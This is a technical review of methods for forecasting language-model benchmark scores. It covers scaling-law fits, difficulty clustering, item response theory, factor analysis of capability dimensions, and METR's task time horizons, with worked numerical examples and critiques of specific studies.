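Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and looked for a close fit to

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b,

where the loss is on text held back from training. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted well. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend at all, or jumped.

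Differences in difficulty can explain only some of these failures. A mix of easy and hard items can produce bends and steps in the average score, but it cannot make the average fall if the success rate on every item rises with scale. A falling score must have another explanation, such as noise or items on which better models really do worse.

The test setting also mattered. Lourie and colleagues could compare two groups' results for ten of the tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in the other's, and the groups had used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one case because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore describes these tasks as tested, and another set of tasks could give a very different share. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques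 may overcome some of the difficulties.

Researchers at Apple replied with a more favourable result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute C, using

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. On twelve benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the math problems in GSM8K. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy roughly tripled the error in their comparison, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

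These results don't contradict the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and twelve popular benchmarks, and they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes the same condition when it describes direct forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues also acknowledge that a benchmark's trend depends on its mix of items, and they suggest sorting items by difficulty to find out when a forecast should work.

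*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, offers another partial reply. It finds that poor tuning of training settings, such as the learning rate, can hide regular trends in small models. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size gave no usable scaling law for loss, but testing 256 gave an accurate one, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters.

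That result concerns loss. To apply it to benchmark scores, the follow-up assumes that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever their loss is the same, and cites earlier evidence for this. But Xu and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same training loss. The way the learning rate changed during training also affected GSM8K scores at a given loss. The two sets of results may come from measuring loss on different text, so they don't settle whether the assumption holds, but they give forecasters a reason to check it before relying on it.

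### Clustering-On-Difficulty

Xu and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, developed a method called Clustering-On-Difficulty. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a ninth with 70 billion. The method has four stages:

1. Each small model answers every item 100 times, with some randomness in its wording, and the researchers record its pass rate, the share of answers that are right. They do the same at the checkpoints just before and after, then average the three results. An item's pass rates, listed in order of model size, describe its difficulty.
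2. A clustering program groups items with similar lists of pass rates. It limits how far an item can be from the centre of its group and requires at least ten items in each group. Items that fit nowhere are left out.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each cluster's accuracy and extend it to the compute of the large model. They keep only clusters whose curves pass certain tests, and call these the predictable subset.
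4. They convert the predicted score on this subset into a score on the full benchmark, using a smooth curve that relates the two in existing models.

The curve in the third stage is

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c),

where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and a, b and c are constants. Setting c to zero gives Krajewski and colleagues' formula with an allowance for guessing. As compute grows, accuracy approaches g + (1 − g) × e^−c, so c limits how high the score can go. Xu and colleagues require a to be above 1, b above 0.1, and c from 0 up to 1. For items with no chance of a lucky guess, this excludes clusters whose accuracy would level off below about 37%.

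They tested the method on eight benchmarks covching math, reasoning, general knowledge, programming and reading. The large model used about 27 times as much training compute as the largest small model, a much longer extrapolation than Krajewski and colleagues attempted. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loss first, then scores | 5.29 | 9.39 |
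| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Extrapolate average pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Several power laws joined together | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Clustering without the fourth stage | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The full method's largest error was on GSM8K. It was not the most accurate method on every benchmark. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, extrapolating pass rates was off by 0.26 points and the full method by 1.05. But the full method had no large errors, which matters because a developer can't know beforehand which benchmark a simpler method will get wrong.

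Xu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the tests for predictable clusters, the average error rose to 2.61 points. With each of four other clustering programs, the average error was between about 2.5 and 3.4 points. Removing the curve's allowance for guessing raised the error on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, from 0.47 to 11.65 points.

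Much of the accuracy comes from Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model about the same size as the one Xu and colleagues want to predict. They use its scores in the fourth stage, in addition to the results of the eight small models. Without Qwen2-72B, the average error is 2.65 points, not much better than the 3.10 for a single exponential curve. Using Qwen2-72B's published scores alone as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.62 points. Combining the two sources reduces it to 1.55.

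The method was less accurate in two further tests. In the first, Xu and colleagues applied the clusters from their ordinary models to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The average prediction error was 3.11 points, and the error on the programming problems in MBPP was 8.11. The doubled error suggests that a question's difficulty depends partly on the model, though Xu and colleagues describe it as largely a property of the question. Clustering still did better on average than a single exponential curve. The second test used the original 70-billion-parameter model after extra training on high-quality data. The average error was 2.18 points, and the error on TriviaQA was 4.76.

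The appendix describes each item's list as having nine pass rates, but the forecast uses only eight small models. The ninth would presumably come from the large model whose scores the method is meant to predict. According to the main text, the researchers kept that model's results out of the clustering, so "nine" is probably a mistake.

A cluster can give accurate forecasts without being a skill. This method groups questions that models of each size get right about equally often, whereas the gradient method groups tokens that the model uses similar parameters to predict. A logic puzzle and a question about dates could share a cluster because they are about equally hard for unrelated reasons, and training a model on more logic puzzles could separate them.

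### Item response theory

Instead of sorting items into groups, forecasters can give each item its own position on a scale. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, places test takers and items on the same scale. In a common version,

chance of a right answer = σ(d × (θ − z)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The test taker's ability is θ, and the item's difficulty is z. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, d, determines how quickly success rises with ability. A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination.

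The chance of success is 10% when d × (θ − z) is −ln 9, or about −2.2, and 90% when it is about 2.2, so it rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/d units of ability. The rise is gradual when d is small and almost a step when d is very large, as with a subtask that depends on a single quantum.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, add a link to training compute. They find that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so

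θ = a × log(compute) + b,

where a and b are constants for a series of models trained in the same way. The predicted benchmark score is the average of the success probabilities of all its items. This avoids the error in the two-item example, because it converts each item to a probability before taking the average.

In the parity example, the spread benchmark rose more gradually than the narrow one. Item response theory gives the same result without assuming that models learn each item in one step. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2, and ability rises by one unit each time compute increases tenfold. The chance of answering an item correctly then rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 units, or about a 160-fold increase in compute. If the difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the benchmark score takes about 5.2 units to rise by the same amount, which is about a 140,000-fold increase.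 If the difficulties were all close to zero, the benchmark score would rise almost as fast as the score on a single item.

How abruptly a benchmark's total score rises depends on how fast ability grows with compute, how sharply each question distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones, and how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A graph of the total score can't separate these factors, so a forecaster needs results for individual questions.

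### Estimates from fifty questions

Item response theory also lets researchers estimate a new model's ability from only a few well-chosen items, once they know how difficult each item is. After each answer, a program updates the estimate and picks the item that should improve it most. Items that are very easy or very hard for the model add little information because the result is almost certain in advance.

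Truong and colleagues used published results from 6,612 checkpoints on 37,682 questions in ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 mixtures of data. Truong and colleagues used five mixtures to estimate the item difficulties and the other 20 to test the method, with 50 questions per benchmark. They repeated this with five random choices of mixtures.

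They describe this as a 99.9% reduction in the number of questions. That would be right for 50 questions in total, but 50 on each of ten benchmarks is 500, a reduction of 98.7%. The figure also leaves out testing the first models on every question, which researchers have to do once for each set of questions.

Truong and colleagues mostly used the probability that a model gave to the right answer to each question, rather than only whether the model chose it. In simulations of the simpler version of the theory, probabilities from two models gave good estimates of difficulty, while right-or-wrong results required at least 64 models. The simulated probabilities contained very little noise, so the advantage is probably smaller with real models.

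The main test was to use results from smaller models to predict which of two data mixtures would give a 1-billion-parameter model the higher score. On the science questions in ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, and on MMLU, the method did about as well as an ordinary scaling law that used the same kind of probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. It showed no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

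Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to items that are too alike. The difficulties in BoolQ have a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 in ARC Challenge. But similar difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In this theory, the information from one item is d² × p × (1 − p), where d is the item's discrimination and p is the chance of success. A test whose items all discriminated sharply and matched the models' ability would therefore distinguish those models very well, so weak discrimination is a more likely cause.

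Predictions of a benchmark score can also be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the HellaSwag scores of larger models to within about 3 points. Choosing between data mixtures is harder when the resulting models have similar scores, because an error of a point or two can reverse their order.

Truong and colleagues also split each benchmark into easy and hard items, estimated each model's ability from the easy ones alone, and used it to predict the curve for the hard ones. Similarly, they used ability estimated on ARC Easy to predict the curve for ARC Challenge. Abilities estimated separately on those two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99, and the predicted curves were generally close to the real ones. Most of the other benchmarks were strongly correlated too, which suggests that many benchmarks measure some of the same abilities.

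These transfer tests are easier than forecasting success on new problems, because the researchers already knew from other models' answers how difficult the hard items were. They also appear to have used models of every size from the first five mixtures, including those with 1 billion parameters. The tests therefore show that a few easy questions can place a new model on an existing scale, but not that the scale extends to models more capable than any used to build it.

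### Questions that small models never answer

Both methods have trouble with items that every available model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues remove any item with a pass rate of zero in all the small models, because the results don't indicate when a larger model will solve it. The small models may still be able to solve some of these items occasionally. If a model solves an item once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 74% chance of failing all 300 attempts across the three checkpoints. In a separate experiment on repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues also removed questions that models almost never got right.

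The fourth stage of Clustering-On-Difficulty brings these items back into the total score, but without evidence from the small models. Suppose 80 of 100 items form the predictable subset, no small model solves any of the other 20, and the large model gets 90% of the subset right. The small models' results are equally consistent with the large model failing all 20 hard items, for a total score of 72%, and solving half of them, for a total score of 82%.

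On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was off by 3.99 points without Qwen2-72B and 0.79 with it. About 77% of the items in MATH belonged to the predictable subset, and many of the hardest did not. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the subset contained 94% of the items, and Qwen2-72B made almost no difference. The comparison model helped where the small models' results were least useful for the forecast. No such model exists for abilities that are new to the whole field, and those are often the abilities people most want to predict.

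Hints are one way to keep these items in the forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe accuracy with a formula whose main part is

σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and the other terms are constants. This resembles item response theory, with compute raising a model's ability and hints lowering the difficulty of the task. The full formula adds a floor and a ceiling. On GSM8K, unaided models stayed near the floor until they had used about 10²² operations in training. When the prompt included half the words of a worked solution, every model with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

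Across several series of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The largest gains came where there was almost no data for fitting an ordinary curve. A curve fitted to only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all AIME competition problems, but the model solved only 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Many forecasters would have rejected the ordinary prediction as absurd, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage.

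The formula still treats the whole benchmark as one question with one difficulty. A hint that makes one problem easy may barely help with another. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K, even with the whole solution in the prompt.

The number of attempts can also change how weak models rank against each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models by their average scores, which were between 1.7% and 3.0%. They then ranked the models by whether they solved each question at least once in several attempts. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with fifty. A forecast about questions near the limit of what models can do therefore has to state the number of attempts.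 Forecasters can also rate difficulty without using models' answers, for example by the time a skilled person needs, which can be measured even for a task that no model has completed.

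## A few ability scales inferred from many benchmarks

Truong and colleagues found that their ability estimates from different benchmarks were mostly strongly correlated. If that is true in general, forecasters may not need a separate curve for every benchmark. They could instead predict a model's position on a few latent ability scales, each shared by many tasks.

### From a table of scores to two scales

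Suppose four models take four benchmarks and get these invented scores, in percent:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

Two numbers, the average score and the lead in mathematics over factual subjects, are enough to describe each model. Model C has an average of 70 and a lead of 10. Adding half the lead to the average gives its score of 75 in algebra and geometry, and subtracting half gives its score of 65 in history and geography.

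Principal component analysis computes such numbers automatically. It finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. In this table, the first component is the average, which accounts for 94% of the variance. The second is the lead in mathematics, which accounts for the other 6%.

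Factor analysis treats error differently. It assumes that each benchmark's variance has a part shared with other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. It builds its scales, called factors, from the shared part only. If the scores on a benchmark have a variance of 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, then

1 = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + ψ,

where each λ is the benchmark's loading on one factor, meaning how strongly the two are related, and ψ is the unique part.

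Suppose the models also take a poetry benchmark and score 80, 20, 20 and 80. These scores are unrelated to the others, but they vary a lot, so principal component analysis makes poetry the second component, ahead of the difference between mathematics and facts. Factor analysis would treat the variation as unique to the poetry benchmark, which is sensible if the scores are unreliable, perhaps because the graders disagreed. But if writing poetry is a real ability, factor analysis would still leave it out until someone added another poetry benchmark.

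Both methods also allow the axes to be rotated. In the original table, a mathematics score and a facts score describe the models just as well as an average and a lead. But the mathematics and facts scores each account for half of the variance and have a correlation of 0.88. So the same table can support the claim that models have one dominant general ability or that they have two closely related abilities.

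### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to make forecasts. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, XWinograd (a test in several languages) and HumanEval (a programming test).

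The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues describe the second as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and code, and the third as programming.

They then made two links. Within a family, each component S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

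S = θ × log C + ν,

where θ and ν are constants for that family. For the first component, this line accounted for over 90% of the variance within each family. The other link runs from the components to the score on a new task:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. The constants in this formula are the same for every family. Families therefore differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level, but models at the same level should get the same score.

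For example, suppose the first component rises by 1 in two families whenever compute increases tenfold, but one family is 0.3 ahead at any given compute. That family needs half as much compute to reach the same level (10^−0.3). If a task depends on this component alone, with β₁ = 4, its score rises from 10% to 90% over 1.1 units, or about a 13-fold increase in compute. If a family has no model in that range, its scores would appear to jump. Models from other families can fill the gap, because the formula puts them all on one curve.

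Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-bench tasks: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues had labelled these tasks emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked the ability and larger ones had it. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They usually divided the models at the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 8.4 × 10²² operations, which put 47 models in the weaker group and 30 in the stronger.

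The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did, and the scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and report that the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is good evidence that some abilities that looked unpredictable follow a regular curve, though the curve can still be steep.

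Many models below the usual dividing line already had almost perfect scores on the arithmetic tests, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the line to a quarter of the compute. They also left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to compute the components, because its problems include arithmetic and would have made the prediction too easy.

A more important limitation is that these tests used the stronger models' own benchmark scores. Predicting how well Llama 3.1 would unscramble words required its scores on MMLU and the other benchmarks, which exist only after the model has been trained. The forecast from compute didn't use those scores, and it had to treat all families alike. To forecast a model before training, a developer would first have to predict its components from earlier models in the same family, and any error in that step would carry over to the task forecast.

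The method is still useful when a new test is expensive to run or when a company keeps its training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. They held out the top tenth of the models, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 in one collection and only GPT-4 in the other. The predictions were accurate, but they were tested on only one or two models per collection. The programming benchmark had a large weight in both prediction formulas.

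They also fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting helped stronger models more, so a forecast based on the same components still has to specify the test conditions.

### Sloth and its three named skills

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to predict the scores of models that nobody has trained yet. They used 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. Their formula for each skill is

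skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant a differs between families and reflects things like data quality. The other constants are the same for all families, so a forecaster can estimate a from a single small model and then predict its larger relatives. The skills determine each benchmark score through an S-shaped curve with an allowance for guessing.

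Treating parameter count and training data separately makes it possible to predict differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as one with 14 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Ruan and colleagues' formula gives both the same ability level if they belong to the same family. *Sloth* found that reasoning depended mostly on model size, so the larger model should be better at it. Knowledge depended strongly on both size and data.

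In the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues left all but the smallest model of a family out of the fitting, then predicted the scores of the omitted models. Their method, which uses a few skills shared between benchmarks, had errors similar to or lower than those of a version that gave each benchmark its own curve. In a separate test, they left out the two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and predicted their HumanEval scores with what they call "decent accuracy".

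They named the three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following after looking at the loadings, and they say the names are subjective. Instruction following depends heavily on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys requests such as using a word a set number of times. A scale that depends mostly on one benchmark adds little to that benchmark's own score, as with the poetry example. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merges with other skills, and with four, the skills no longer fit this interpretation. They interpreted the three-skill version because it gave the best predictions on the combined data, which is a good reason for a forecaster but doesn't show that models have three skills.

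### One, three or eight dimensions

Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, ranging from general language understanding to social and ethical judgment. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

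| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How they chose the number | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Variance covered and prediction accuracy | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Comparison with random data | 1 |

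Part of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many dimensions to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps a dimension if it accounts for more variance than a single average benchmark does. With 44 tasks, a dimension has to cover more than 2.3% of the variance, but with 10 benchmarks it has to cover more than 10%. A study with more tasks can therefore find more dimensions even if the models are the same. Maimon and colleagues also wanted their factors to cover 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it is larger than those that appear by chance in random tables of the same size. The single factor they found would not meet the 85% standard.

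The results also depend on which models are included. Models C and D in the invented table have the same average and differ only in their balance between mathematics and facts. If we keep only those two, that dimension covers all of the variance, up from 6% in the full table.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured this effect on real leaderboards with an effective number of dimensions,

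d = 1 ÷ (v₁² + v₂² + …),

where each v is the share of variance that one component covers. Two equally important components give d = 2, while the shares of 94% and 6% in the invented table give about 1.1. On a leaderboard with six benchmarks, d was 1.88 for all 458 models and 2.86 for the better half. On a set of 12 benchmarks, it rose from 2.11 to 4.80. Weak and strong models differ on almost everything, which makes one general dimension dominate, whereas strong models differ more in what they are good at.

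Random error also accounts for more of the difference between models with similar scores, and it can raise d. Wang reports that the results hold under several methods of filtering out this error. But the pattern didn't hold in another set, with 31 benchmarks and 49 leading models, where d was 7.12 for all the models and 5.71 for the better half.

Maimon and colleagues found that their eight factors changed little when they removed 30% of the models at random, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular models. Keeping only the strongest models would be a harder test, because a random sample has roughly the same mix of weak and strong models as the full set.

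In Burnell and colleagues' smaller sample, two OpenAI models account for about 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. On the reasoning factor, text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11, while the next model scored 1.04. The reported correlation between reasoning and instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, is 0.44, but the published scores give only about 0.2 without these two models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the fit "somewhat poor", though a second statistical method also produced three factors.

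A dimension can appear only if the benchmarks include something that measures it. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks tested language modelling, mostly by measuring how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and these tasks formed a separate factor. Ruan and colleagues, who had no such tasks, did not find this dimension. Researchers also choose the tasks partly by hand. Burnell and colleagues started with 34 and dropped seven, some because of missing data and others because they had no clear link to a cognitive ability.

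The same benchmark can end up under quite different headings:

| Benchmark | Burnell and colleagues | Maia Polo and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Reasoning | Specialist knowledge; precision |
| MMLU | Reasoning; comprehension | Reasoning | Fine-grained entailment and bias |
| HellaSwag | Comprehension | Knowledge | General language understanding |

Some of these differences are only in naming. But a forecast that "reasoning" will rise by a certain amount means little unless the forecaster says whose scale it refers to. The data also support some scales more firmly than others. The two highest positive task loadings on social and ethical judgment are 0.38 and 0.33, so the factor accounts for only about 14% and 11% of the variance in those tasks' scores. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

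### A single index for an incomplete table

Few models have been tested on all the major benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy for new models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address both problems by assuming that a single dimension of ability underlies all the scores. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on their method and updates the index as new results appear.

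They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the scores a complete table would contain. Their formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

This has the same form as item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 79%. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they took.

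The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set Winogrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and the published index uses a different scale. Users can't interpret a forecast of "4.4 units" until someone converts it into scores or tasks. The conversion is least reliable for new benchmarks on which no model does well because, according to Ho and colleagues, the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

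Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe what models can do, and their prediction errors show some of what it misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

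A second scale could represent this difference, with programming at one end and images at the other. It would improve predictions for Claude and Gemini models, but it would describe the priorities of two companies. If Anthropic put more work into images, the scale might stop being useful.

### Scales that describe differences between models

The same applies to the other scales, because all of them come from differences between existing models. If every model in a table can copy a sentence perfectly, copying scores don't vary and can't contribute to any scale, even though copying is a real ability with a circuit behind it. Mathematics and coding can also share a scale even if models use separate circuits for them, because companies that collect a lot of mathematics tend to collect a lot of code too.

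Model size can create a shared scale in a similar way. Suppose A and B in the invented table are small models and C and D are large ones. Across all four, mathematics and facts have a correlation of 0.88. But within each size, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at facts, so the correlation is −1. Someone who compared only models of the same size would conclude that one ability improves at the expense of the other.

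In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that both main approaches can end up measuring model size instead of ability. According to Kearns, factor analysis, borrowed from psychology, ignores model size, so its factors often turn out to be proxies for size. Observational scaling laws use principal components, which ignore measurement error, and their main component also ends up as a proxy for size.

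Kearns therefore proposes a combined model in which an AI model's size affects a few abilities, and these abilities produce its benchmark scores, with some error. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, the combined model removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

However, the factors can capture more than model size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with the other two factors, so size accounts for about half of the variance in comprehension and a quarter in each of the others. Ruan and colleagues' components also predicted new tasks better than model size did. A link with size is useful to forecasters because developers know how large a model will be before they train it, but it is a problem when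 someone treats an ability scale as evidence that several benchmarks measure one ability.

### Abilities that no benchmark tests

No statistical method can recover an ability that the benchmarks don't test. If the invented table had left out both history and geography, one number would have described each model instead of two, and the remaining scores would not have shown that anything was missing.

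To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Wang split 12 benchmarks into random halves 500 times and ranked the better half of the models on each set of six. The two sets put different models first in 92% of the trials, so a model that leads on one set of benchmarks may not lead on another. This doesn't make the rankings useless, since the leading models had very similar scores and small differences could easily change their order.

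Wang also calculates how far apart two models must be for a leaderboard to rank them reliably. For the leaderboard with six benchmarks, the threshold is 21.2 standardised units. But by Wang's figures, every model there is within 5.05 units of the average, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart. The threshold would rule out every comparison on that leaderboard, which makes it too cautious to be useful in practice.

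### Prediction without a mechanism

A scale can be useful for forecasting without corresponding to anything inside a model. A student's average exam result helps predict the next one, whether or not the student's brain contains a single general ability. A scale used for forecasting should therefore be judged by whether it predicts scores that were not used to make it. Evidence for this comes from tests such as Ruan and colleagues' check against 20 later models, not from a convincing name for a component.

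This also makes rotation less important. Suppose a physics score in the invented example is three-quarters of the mathematics score plus a quarter of the facts score, which gives 72.5 for model C. The average plus a quarter of the lead gives the same result, 70 + 2.5. Rotating the axes changes the names and the weights but not the prediction. Dropping a dimension does change the prediction. Without the lead, it would be 70 for both C and D, although their true scores would be 72.5 and 67.5.

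More elaborate scales don't always predict better. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the 13 models in both sets, the average of the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. Maimon and colleagues reply that a few tasks resembling Arena conversations produced most of that agreement, and that separate skills are more informative about what a model is good at. That may be true, but the plain average was still better for predicting the Arena ranking.

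The defence works only while the relation between the scale and the task stays the same. Training a model specifically for programming can break a relation that held for general models. Ruan and colleagues reduced this risk by including model families trained mainly on code, so that their components could separate such models from general ones.

Tasks that every existing model fails are a problem here, as they are for methods based on item difficulty. A developer may be able to predict the next model's position on the scale but cannot tell what position such a task requires.

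## Time horizons and dated milestones: what forecasters predict

METR, a research non-profit, rates the difficulty of tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. It uses these ratings to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters now predict when models will reach particular time horizons, as well as when events such as a competition win or the arrival of human-level AI will happen.

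### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's human time is the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

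Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, and h and β are constants for each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. This is item response theory with one change: human time replaces a difficulty estimated from the models' own answers.

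A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish them several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task. By that rule, the exercise of ten sums would be a very short task, even for a model that usually fails it.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at about the same rate. Extending the trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

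### Eleven doublings from 10% to 90%

A horizon that doubles every few months sounds like sudden progress, but average success on tasks of any one length rises slowly. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to calculate the slope:

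1. Going from 289 to 27 minutes halves the task length 3.42 times, because log₂(289/27) = 3.42.
2. Over that range, the log odds of success rise from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Each halving therefore adds about 0.41.
3. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, in the log odds. At 0.41 each, that takes about 11 halvings of the task length, or 11 doublings of the horizon.

With the same slope, average success on eight-hour tasks would change as follows:

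| 50% horizon | Average success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 10% |
| 1 hour | 23% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 77% |
| 342 hours | 90% |

At one doubling every seven months, the whole rise would take about six years.

The calculation assumes that every model has the same slope as Opus 4.5, whereas Kwa and colleagues gave each model its own slope, β. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for their models, the rise takes only six to eight doublings. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter. Its slope is uncertain because METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

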